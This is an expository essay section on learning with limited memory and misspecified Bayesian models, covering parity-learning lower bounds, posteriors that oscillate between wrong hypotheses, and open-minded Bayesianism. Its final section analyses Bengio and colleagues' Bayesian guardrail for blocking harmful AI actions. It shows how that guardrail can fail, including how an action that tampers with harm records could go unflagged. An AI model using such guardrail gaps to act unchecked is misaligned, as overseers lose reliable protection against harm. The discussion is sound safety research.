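### More possible truths

Estimating a coin's bias is harder when the bias can be any number. Berg and colleagues report a proof by Leighton and Rivest that the lowest mean squared error for a machine with $S$ memory states is of order $1/S$. One machine that achieves this stores only a count of heads, which it updates as if each new toss replaced a randomly chosen one in a window of $S-1$ tosses. If the true bias is 2/3, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.015 with 10 bits of memory and about 0.0005 with 20 bits. Recording 1,023 actual tosses would take 1,023 bits and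 give an estimate no more accurate than the 10-bit machine's. But the machine's estimate keeps fluctuating forever, as a tracking learner's does.

Leung, who made Savage's distinction between small and big worlds a matter of degree, studies a learner with $N$ possible truths and $M$ memory states. According to the October 2026 revision of the paper, the learner behaves almost like a Bayesian in the long run if $N/M$ is small enough. For a given problem, the long-run loss from wrong guesses is less than

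$$K\,r^{\lfloor (M-1)/N\rfloor},$$

where $K$ and $r$ are constants that depend on the problem, $r$ is below 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. Leung proves this with a machine shaped like a star. It has a central memory state and one branch for each possible truth. Evidence for a truth moves the learner outwards along that truth's branch, and evidence for another truth sometimes moves it back. With 1,024 memory states, each branch has 511 states if there are 2 possible truths, 10 if there are 100, and only 1 if there are 1,000.

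This requirement is easier to meet than it seems. If there are $2^{1000}$ possible truths, naming one takes 1,000 bits. A learner with 1,100 bits has $2^{100}$ memory states for each truth, so its world is small. Leung proves that the long-run error goes to zero if the number of truths $N$ grows like $M^h$, where $M$ is the number of memory states and $h$ is below 1, assuming that the truths stay distinguishable and no single observation can be overwhelming evidence. In bits, this growth condition means that the memory is longer than the name of the truth by some fixed percentage.

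If $N$ instead grows at least as fast as $M$, the learner has at most a fixed number of memory states per truth, however large its memory becomes. If, in addition, no vanishingly small share of the truths has a sizeable share of the prior, the learner's long-run chance of guessing correctly goes to zero.

Leung's result concerns the infinite long run, and a learner could take an enormous time to leave a wrong branch with $2^{100}$ states. The count of memory states also omits the rule for moving between them, which can be long or hard to calculate. For an embedded agent, the learning time and the complexity of this rule could both matter more than the number of memory states.

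### Ignoring possibilities and disagreeing forever

A learner in a big world may do best to ignore some of the possible truths. Suppose there are three equally likely truths and three kinds of signal. The signal that matches the truth has probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/4. A learner with three memory states can guess whichever truth matches the latest signal and be right half of the time. If it instead rules out the third truth from the start and uses all three memory states to tell the first two apart, it is right almost 80% of the time when the truth is one of those two and never right otherwise, for an average of about 53%. In this example, ignoring one truth is better whenever the matching signal is less than three times as likely as each of the others.

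The advantage of ignoring some truths grows with the number of possible truths. Leung also considers learners that treat all the truths they don't ignore alike. With 100 equally likely truths and 100 memory states, the best of these learners ignores some truths unless the matching signal is about 99 times as likely as each of the others.

For any fixed problem, a large enough memory makes it best not to ignore any possibility. But Leung also shows that for any size of memory, there is some problem in which ignoring a possibility is best, for example because it is very unlikely, matters little or is hard to tell from another. So the ratio $N/M$ alone doesn't determine whether the learner should ignore something. For example, with the 0.501 and 0.499 coins and 64 memory states, $N/M$ is only 1/32. Yet by Hellman and Cover's general formula, if one coin starts out more than about 1.66 times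 as likely as the other, the learner can't do better than always name that coin, whatever the tosses. An exact Bayesian with the same prior would learn which coin it was.

Two learners with limited memory can also disagree forever about the same data. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 90% or 10%, with prior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ann has one memory state, so she can give only one answer, and "fair" is the best one. Bob has two memory states, so he can give two answers. If he names the 90% coin after heads and the 10% coin after tails, he is right 54% of the time on average. Any method that uses "fair" and one of the others is right at most 53% of the time. Ann and Bob start with the same prior and see the same tosses, but they never give the same answer. Leung proves that cases like this exist, and that disagreement vanishes as both learners' memories become large relative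 to the number of possible truths.

Ann and Bob have seen the same data, but neither has it any more. *Solomonoff induction without perfect memory*, a forum post, addresses this case by treating the learner's present memory state as its only evidence. The learner has to infer both its past and its future from that state. Each hypothesis is a program that generates a sequence of states, and the later the present state appears in the sequence, the less weight the hypothesis gets. Without this penalty, a very short program that counted through every possible state would explain any memory. The post sets aside the problem of computing all this, so it describes what an ideal but forgetful learner should believe, not how to predict with a small memory.

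### When data are limited as well

Seeing more examples can make up for a small memory, but sometimes the number required is impractically large. In parity learning, the environment has a secret string of $d$ bits. It repeatedly shows the learner a question, which is a random string of $d$ bits, followed by the answer. The answer is 1 if the secret has an odd number of ones in the positions where the question has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the secret is 1011 and the question is 1101, the secret's bits in those positions are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0.

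Each answer is a linear equation about the secret. A learner that stores the equations can solve them after slightly more than $d$ questions, using about $d^2$ bits. A learner with only slightly more than $d$ bits can instead test every possible secret in turn, which takes an exponential number of questions. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner with fewer than $d^2/25$ bits of memory needs an exponential number of questions.

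For $d$ = 1,000, the secret takes 1,000 bits to store, and a learner with a million bits of memory (125 kilobytes) needs little more than 1,000 questions to learn it. The theorem applies to learners with fewer than 40,000 bits (5 kilobytes). Berg and colleagues put the minimum number of questions for these learners at $2^{d/25}$, or about $10^{12}$. The constants in Raz's proof give a weaker bound for the same memory, about $2^{d/60}$, or 100,000 questions. For learners with fewer than 10,000 bits, Raz's proof gives a minimum of about $10^{20}$ questions, which would take 3,700 years at a billion questions a second.

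The proof starts with learners whose memory states each stand for a set of equations about the secret. To find the secret, such a learner must at some point reach a state that contains at least $d/5$ independent equations. For any one such state, chosen in advance, a random question is very unlikely to help the learner towards its equations, and this would have to happen $d/5$ times. The chance of ever reaching that state is therefore about $2^{-cd^2}$ for some constant $c > 0$. With too few memory states, the sum of these chances is still tiny. The hard part of Raz's proof is to show that a learner can't get around this limit by storing something other than equations.

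Raz's application of the theorem to encryption shows that prediction fails too. Until it has seen exponentially many questions, a learner with too little memory can't predict the next answer noticeably better than a coin toss, so it loses about 0.693 nats per answer. After 100,000 questions it would have lost about 69,000 nats. An exact Bayesian that gave equal weight to every secret would lose at most 1,000 ln 2, or 693 nats, in total.

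Reading the same data again may not make up for a small memory. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a result by Garg, Raz and Tal that learners that read the whole sequence twice need at least $2^{c\sqrt d}$ questions, for some constant $c$, if their memory grows more slowly than $d^{1.5}$ bits.

Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge is almost useless. A learner that knows all but ten bits of the secret can answer only about one question in a thousand. Partial knowledge is more useful for most of what people predict. However, Raz later extended the result to a large class of learning problems, and *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) notes that the lower bound also applies to secrets with few ones. A memory slightly longer than a description of the truth can therefore be enough with unlimited data, as Leung's result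 suggests, but far too small for a learner with a limited lifetime.

### Predicting from a short window

A learner can predict well without identifying the hidden process, and prediction may take less memory. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, show that the most recent observations are often enough. Their result depends on how much information the past and the future share, which *Predictability, complexity and learning* calls predictive information. It is the expected reduction in log loss on the whole future from knowing the whole past. If it is $I$ nats, the best forecaster that sees only the last $\ell$ observations has an average extra loss of at most

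$$\frac{I}{\ell}\text{ nats per symbol}$$

compared with a forecaster who knows the true distribution and the entire past.

The proof is short if the environment's statistics don't change over time. A forecaster who knows the true distribution but starts watching only now would save at most $I$ nats in total over the next $\ell$ symbols by knowing the past, an average of at most $I/\ell$ per symbol. A forecaster who has already seen $\ell$ symbols has seen at least as many as the first forecaster had at any of those steps, so its expected extra loss on the next symbol is also at most $I/\ell$.

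In a hidden Markov process, the environment moves between hidden states and the learner sees only symbols that depend on them. With $n$ hidden states, the past and future share at most $\ln n$ nats of information, however slowly the hidden state changes. For 1,024 hidden states this is 6.93 nats, so predicting from only the last 70 symbols adds an average loss below 0.1 nats per symbol. For example, suppose the environment endlessly repeats a random sequence of 1,024 bits. The last 30 bits almost certainly identify the current place in the cycle, so a learner can predict the next bit from them.

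The "short memory" in the title is the window, but the learner also has to know what tends to follow each window. The repeating sequence contains only 1,024 different windows, so a table of them is small. In general, there are $2^{70}$ possible windows of 70 bits, or about $10^{21}$, and a simple learner needs a separate entry for each. Sharan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can succeed in every case with much less data than this simple learner, if certain standard problems are as hard as researchers believe. For small alphabets, the problem is parity learning when some of the answers are wrong. So a short window doesn't remove the difficulty that Raz found.

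The guarantee also covers only the average error. If an important fact from long ago affects one prediction in a million, a model with a short window can get that prediction wrong every time with almost no effect on the average. Sharan and colleagues consider this a reason to doubt average error as a measure for tasks such as understanding a story, where no short passage contains the plot.

### Finite worlds that need infinitely many beliefs

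Exact prediction can require infinite memory even if the world has only two hidden states and the learner knows all the probabilities. In the example of the economy that is either good or bad in each period, assume that the economy stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9 and that a signal matches it with probability 0.8. The learner starts with a belief of 0.5 that the economy is good. Its belief that the economy will be good in the next period is 0.74 after one good signal, 0.835 after two, and 0.862 after three. A good signal followed by a bad one gives 0.433, while the opposite order gives 0.567. Longer histories keep producing new beliefs, and the learner needs a separate memory state for each one.

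Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain in *Divergent Predictive States* that this is usual for hidden Markov processes. In one of their examples, a process with two hidden states and two symbols leads to beliefs that form a Cantor set, which is what remains of a line after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Because the set has uncountably many points, there is generally no finite formula even for the lowest possible log loss per symbol, but Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) show how to calculate it numerically in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*.

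This is a serious obstacle to exact prediction but a small one to good prediction. In the economy example, the learner can store the logarithm of its odds and round it to the nearest 0.01 after each period. This leaves about 440 possible values, which fit into nine bits. The rounding errors don't build up, because the chance that the economy has changed shrinks the effect of any earlier error by at least a fifth each period. Rounding adds less than 0.0001 nats of loss per signal, though this extra loss never falls to zero.

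Rounded beliefs can also use memory better than a window of recent signals, because signals from before the window still affect the belief. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) studies how quickly the loss falls as a learner stores more of these approximate beliefs. The rate depends on the fractal dimension of the full set of beliefs, which measures how densely they fill the space of possible beliefs. The paper finds that predictors with a fixed window can do badly on such processes, and that storing approximate beliefs does substantially better.

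## What a learner does when the truth is not among its hypotheses

The learner that rounds its beliefs about the economy loses very little, because it starts from the correct hypothesis. An embedded agent may have no correct hypothesis, because it never thought of one or because it can't store or run one. How much this matters depends on which false hypotheses it has. The agent usually settles on one if it is clearly the best, but its beliefs may never settle if several are equally good.

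### The closest hypothesis wins

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 2/3 or that it is 1/3. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.010 nats per toss for the 2/3 hypothesis and 0.148 for the 1/3 hypothesis. After 100 tosses, heads lead tails by about 20, so the odds for the 2/3 hypothesis are about a million to 1. From then on, the learner forecasts a 66.7% chance of heads instead of 60%. Over a million tosses, its total log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by about 9,700 nats, while the excess for a learner with a uniform prior over all biases would be less than 7.

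Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a finite class and independent observations, this follows from the law of large numbers. If $D(\nu)$ is the divergence of hypothesis ν from the truth per observation, then after $n$ observations its posterior weight is roughly proportional to

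$$w_\nu\,e^{-nD(\nu)},$$

so the hypotheses with the smallest $D$ end up with nearly all the weight. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

The hypothesis closest in KL divergence may not be the most useful one. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the learner's two hypotheses are "always heads" and "fair coin". The first tail rules out "always heads", so the learner assigns heads a probability of 1/2 from then on, even though always guessing heads would be right 99% of the time.

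### Observations that depend on the past

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends Berk's result to environments in which each symbol can depend on everything before it. It replaces the divergence per toss with a divergence rate, a hypothesis's long-run average extra log loss per symbol. If $h(\nu)$ is the rate for ν and $h_{\min}$ is the lowest rate in the class, the posterior weight of ν shrinks roughly like $e^{-n(h(\nu)-h_{\min})}$.

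This requires each hypothesis's average loss to converge to its long-run rate. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if past performance were no guide to the future. Some hypotheses must also have a finite rate, which rules out a class made up only of hypotheses like "always heads".

The prior must also give very little weight to hypotheses whose errors take a long time to show. For example, after any run of observations, the hypothesis "everything so far will now repeat forever" fits the data perfectly. It soon fails, but by then another hypothesis of the same kind fits the longer record. If the prior gives these hypotheses too much weight, the posterior can keep moving from one to the next. The most weight they can safely have depends on how wrong the best hypothesis is, so nobody can check this condition from the prior alone.

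Shalizi illustrates the theorem with an environment that prints 1s in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. After a 0 or a complete pair of 1s, it prints a 0 or starts a new pair, each with probability 1/2. The learner considers every rule that bases its forecast on some fixed number of recent symbols and gives every symbol a positive probability. All these rules are false, because when those recent symbols are all 1s, they don't show whether the block's length so far is odd or even.

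The false rules still predict very well. With a window of 10 symbols, the best rule loses only about 0.005 nats per symbol more than the true distribution, and with 20 symbols, only about 0.0002. The posterior keeps moving to longer windows, and the learner's average error goes to zero. But the learner always treats the sequence 0, 1, 0 as possible, even though it can't occur.

Shalizi also states that the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's forecast and the true probabilities eventually stays at or below $h_{\min}$. With dependent data, this can hold only on average. Suppose a learner's single hypothesis is correct except about what follows an alarm, which rings once in a thousand steps. The hypothesis has a tiny divergence rate, but the learner's forecast after each alarm never improves.

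### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Berk's abstract mentions an example in which the asymptotic carrier contains several hypotheses and the posterior never settles on one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through a simple case in which a fair coin is equally far from two biased ones.

Suppose the learner considers only the 2/3 coin and the 1/3 coin, and the real coin is fair. Its odds for the 2/3 coin are still 2 to the power of the lead of heads over tails, but the lead is now a random walk with no tendency to go either way. It returns to zero infinitely often, though the average wait for a return is infinite. Between returns it can go very far, so the learner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then almost certain of the other, and so on forever. The typical figures are:

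| Tosses | Typical lead of either side | Odds for the favoured coin | Total extra loss (nats) | Extra loss per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 256 to 1 | 3.8 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 80 | $10^{24}$ to 1 | 562 | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | $10^{240}$ to 1 | 58,600 | 0.059 |

After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 7% chance that the odds are below 1,000 to 1. The loss per toss approaches 0.059 nats, the divergence of either hypothesis from the truth, and does not fall with more tosses. Before the first toss, the learner forecast 1/2, which is exactly right, so it would have lost nothing if it had ignored all the evidence and kept that forecast.

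MIRI lists five things that can go wrong without realizability, and this example shows several of them. The posterior oscillates forever. The forecasts are miscalibrated, because when the learner gives heads a 2/3 chance, the coin lands heads only half the time. Estimates of hidden quantities are wrong too. If one factory makes all the 2/3 coins and another makes all the 1/3 coins, the learner is usually almost certain which factory made this coin, although neither did.

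MIRI also warns that estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance each day of losing a billion dollars, which is an average loss of 1,000 dollars a day. A hypothesis that puts the chance at one in ten million implies an average loss of only 100 dollars a day. Its extra log loss is about 1.4 nats over a million days, so slightly better predictions of something else could make the learner give it the most weight.

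The relative-loss guarantee still holds, but it only keeps the learner's loss close to that of the better of its two hypotheses, and both lose an average of 0.059 nats per toss more than the true distribution would.

Adding more biases to the learner's hypotheses fixes its forecasts but may not fix its other beliefs. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, considers a learner that gives probability 1/2 to "biased towards heads" and 1/2 to "biased towards tails", and spreads each half evenly over the biases in that range. If the coin is fair, the learner's estimate of the bias converges to 1/2, but its belief in "biased towards heads" does not converge to a fixed value. Autzen cites a proof by Yang that, after a very large number of tosses, this belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

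This happens because the uncertainty in the learner's estimate shrinks at the same rate as the estimate's distance from 1/2, so the distance stays about the same relative to the uncertainty. The learner therefore has a 20% chance of being more than 90% sure of one direction or the other, whether it has seen ten thousand tosses or ten billion.

A learner's odds only compare its hypotheses with each other, but it can notice that something is wrong by also checking whether its favored hypothesis fits the data. The 2/3 coin would give about 6,667 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 47. If a learner is almost certain of the 2/3 coin but has seen only 5,040 heads, that is about 35 standard deviations too low. Autzen calls a Bayesian who makes checks like this "humble" and one who relies on posterior probabilities alone "overconfident."

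### When an average beats everything in it

A mixture of false hypotheses can predict better than any of them. Shalizi shows that the mixture's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a term that grows with the disagreement among their predictions. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the learner's two hypotheses give heads a probability of 2/3 and 1/3. An equal mixture of the two gives heads its true probability of 1/2, although each hypothesis on its own loses an average of 0.059 nats per toss. But Bayes' rule doesn't keep the two weights equal as the learner sees more tosses.

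Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen reported in 2017 that a Bayesian learner can predict badly even in ordinary regression when the truth is not among its hypotheses. In one example, the learner fits 100 points with polynomials of degree up to 50. About half the points lie exactly at (0, 0), and the rest scatter around a flat line. The learner wrongly assumes that the scatter is the same everywhere. The flat line is the best curve in its class, but the posterior gives more weight to wiggly curves, and their average predicts new points much worse than the flat line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), which made the assumption correct, the same method worked well.

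The wiggly curves agree at zero and differ elsewhere, so their mixture predicts little scatter at zero and more elsewhere. This pattern matches the data, and no single curve can produce it. The mixture therefore has a good log loss, as the relative-loss guarantee requires, but it estimates the curve poorly. With a fixed maximum degree, results like Berk's still imply that the posterior will eventually concentrate on the best curve. But in experiments where the degree could keep growing, the posterior moved to worse and worse models as the data increased.

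Their remedy is to slow learning by raising each hypothesis's probability for the observation to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Their method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η and picks the one for which a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior would have best predicted each new observation. This penalizes a posterior full of hypotheses that predict well only in combination. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, and the fitted curve stayed close to the flat line.

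With η = 0.01, the odds after 10,000 tosses of the fair coin would be about 1.7 to 1 instead of about $10^{24}$ to 1. The forecast would be 54.5% instead of 66.7%, and the loss on the next toss would fall from 0.059 nats to 0.004. But with η fixed, the odds would still become extreme eventually. The learner would also need 100 times as many tosses to become equally sure of the 2/3 coin if that were the true one.

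Bervoets, Faure and Renou also study departures from Bayes' rule in Berk's setting, and they identify a benefit available to a learner with no opponent. Earlier work had found other benefits in games, where a person who updates in an unusual way can get others to reveal more information.

### Beliefs that change the data

The learner's beliefs don't affect the coin, but an agent that acts on its beliefs affects what it observes next, and this can make its beliefs cycle. In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko gave an example in which a monopolist with a wrong model of demand never stops changing its price.

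A simpler example works in the same way. Each day a shopkeeper offers one item at either 2 or 3 dollars and observes whether it sells. The shopkeeper considers two hypotheses, strong demand and weak demand, and both are false:

| | Chance of a sale at 2 dollars | Chance of a sale at 3 dollars | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 dollars |
| Weak demand | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 dollars |
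| Truth | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 dollars |

At 2 dollars, the sales match strong demand, so the shopkeeper comes to believe demand is strong and raises the price. At 3 dollars, the sales match weak demand, so the shopkeeper lowers the price again. Neither belief can last, because each leads to a price that produces evidence against it.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) analyzes agents like this one. Previous work had either assumed that the agent's action converges or proved it for particular applications. This paper tracks how often the agent has taken each action, which determines the mix of evidence it has seen. The shopkeeper's evidence for strong demand builds up at 0.116 nats per day at the low price, and the evidence for weak demand at 0.339 nats per day at the high price. In the long run the two totals must balance, so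 the shopkeeper charges the high price on about 26% of days. Average revenue is about 1.57 dollars a day, compared with 1.80 for always charging 2 dollars.

Unlike the swings in the fair-coin example, these don't keep growing, because the price changes whenever the shopkeeper's belief crosses the point where the two prices look equally good. But the shopkeeper always underestimates the effect of price on sales, because raising the price lowers the chance of a sale by 60 percentage points, while under the two hypotheses the drop is only 20 or 40. This resembles the last problem on MIRI's list, a failure to identify causes and effects.

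A false model can also have the opposite effect and keep the agent choosing a worse action. Suppose the true chance of a sale is 0.7 at both prices. The sales rate at 2 dollars then matches the weak-demand hypothesis, and the rate at 3 dollars matches the strong-demand hypothesis. The shopkeeper may settle on 2 dollars and earn 1.40 a day on average, never discovering that the higher price would bring in 2.10.

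Caring more about the future doesn't necessarily help an agent's beliefs converge. In 2017, Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack gave an example with three actions in which a shortsighted agent's beliefs converge but a sufficiently patient agent's do not. A patient agent is more willing to take an action for the information it provides, and if the agent's model is wrong, that information can keep its beliefs from settling.

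### Adding hypotheses along the way

Under standard Bayesian updating, a shopkeeper who later thinks of the true demand can't add it to the list, because a hypothesis left out at the start keeps zero weight forever. An older proposal in philosophy is that a learner should work with the hypotheses people have seriously suggested so far and add others as they come up. de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, traces it to Putnam and the philosopher Abner Shimony. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed several versions of it under the name open-minded Bayesianism.

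Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, asked whether such a learner is sure to converge once someone has suggested the true hypothesis. The learner is sure to converge if there is a finite limit on how many new hypotheses will arrive, because after the last one it is an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth.

New hypotheses may keep arriving, however, because nobody knows when the true one is on the list. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the learner already has the correct hypothesis. Somebody keeps proposing new hypotheses under which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the learner gives each one a weight of 15% when it arrives. Each time, the learner's probability for tails is at least 15% when it should be 10%, so its forecasts never converge.

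Giving new hypotheses a small prior weight and then updating them on the old data doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has seen the data can propose a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. A prior weight of 1/200 is enough to give such a hypothesis a posterior weight above 1/10 after ten typical tosses of the 90% coin, and a prior weight of $10^{-15}$ is enough after 100.

Even limiting the total prior weight of all new hypotheses is not enough. Suppose the coin is fair, the learner has the correct hypothesis, and it has reserved half of its prior weight for new ones. It gives the first new hypothesis half of the reserve, the second a quarter, and so on, so the tenth has a prior weight of $2^{-11}$. Suppose the tenth arrives 13 tosses after the ninth and assigns probability 1 to all the data so far, while every other hypothesis has given each of those 13 tosses a probability of 1/2.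 The other hypotheses then have a combined weight of at most $2^{-13}$ before rescaling, so the tenth has at least 80% of the posterior. If its next forecast is biased, the learner's will be too. The same can happen with each later hypothesis if the gap between arrivals grows by one toss each time.

In this example, the learner gives the truth a positive prior weight, but its forecasts never converge. The convergence theorem doesn't apply because it requires a prior that the learner could have written down before seeing the data. Here, each new hypothesis depends on the data so far. A list covering every possible sequence of data would need a different new hypothesis for each, and their prior weights would add up to far more than 1.

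Sterkenburg and de Heide solve this by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. The learner treats a new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past observations the same probability as the learner itself did, and it still limits the total weight given to new hypotheses. This restores a form of convergence, because the learner's forecasts for the next symbol approach the true probabilities.

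The drawback is that a good new hypothesis gets no credit for fitting the earlier data. Suppose the learner with only the 2/3 and 1/3 coins adds "fair coin" after 10,000 tosses, with a weight of 1/1,024. The new hypothesis gains about 0.059 nats per toss on the currently leading hypothesis, so it needs about 120 more tosses to match its weight. That delay is a small drawback compared with never having the hypothesis, but a learner still needs some way to think of it, a question Sterkenburg and de Heide deliberately leave aside.

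### A safety bound that needs the true theory

Bengio and colleagues want to use Bayesian beliefs to stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions. Before each action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Nobody knows the true theory of the world, so the guardrail estimates the probability under every theory that is still plausible and uses the highest result. If the true theory is one of these, the estimate can't be too low.

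If the observations are independent, the guardrail can eventually rely on a single cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. For dependent observations, Bengio and colleagues use the result that the true theory rarely loses much of its posterior probability. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept.

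This can make the guardrail very cautious. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024 and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 1/102,400. Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated gambling machine that had ten levers and exploded if a reward was too high. There were up to 1,024 possible theories of how the machine worked. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how the guardrail behaves when it is missing.

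Suppose heads on the fair coin means harm, and the guardrail has only the 1/3 and 2/3 theories, with equal prior weights. For a 1% chance of failure, it can set α just below 0.5%. Once tails lead by 8, the 2/3 theory has less than 0.4% of the posterior, so the guardrail drops it and estimates the probability of harm at 1/3. If it blocks only actions with an estimate above 0.4, it will allow an action that causes harm half of the time. After 10,000 tosses, tails will lead by at least 8 in nearly half of all runs.

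Bengio and colleagues note that for independent observations, the convergence result also holds with the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence in place of the truth itself. But the bound on harm can still fail. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the posterior converges on the theory that heads has probability 2/3. If tails means harm, the guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm converges to 1/3, which is below the true value of 0.4.

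Data may not reveal the missing theory, either. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions until the recording fails, so evidence can't favour either before then. A guardrail with both theories and a small enough α keeps both and can block an action that would tamper with the records. One with only the second theory will predict its observations perfectly but will predict no harm from the tampering.

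Bengio and colleagues propose, as an open problem, deriving bounds from partial explanations, so that no single theory has to model everything correctly. Infra-Bayesian laws are partial in this way. For the fair coin, the law "the probability of harm is between 1/3 and 2/3" is true, although neither of the guardrail's precise theories is. The law's worst case gives an estimate of 2/3. This is too high but safe, and it doesn't depend on how many more heads than tails have come up.
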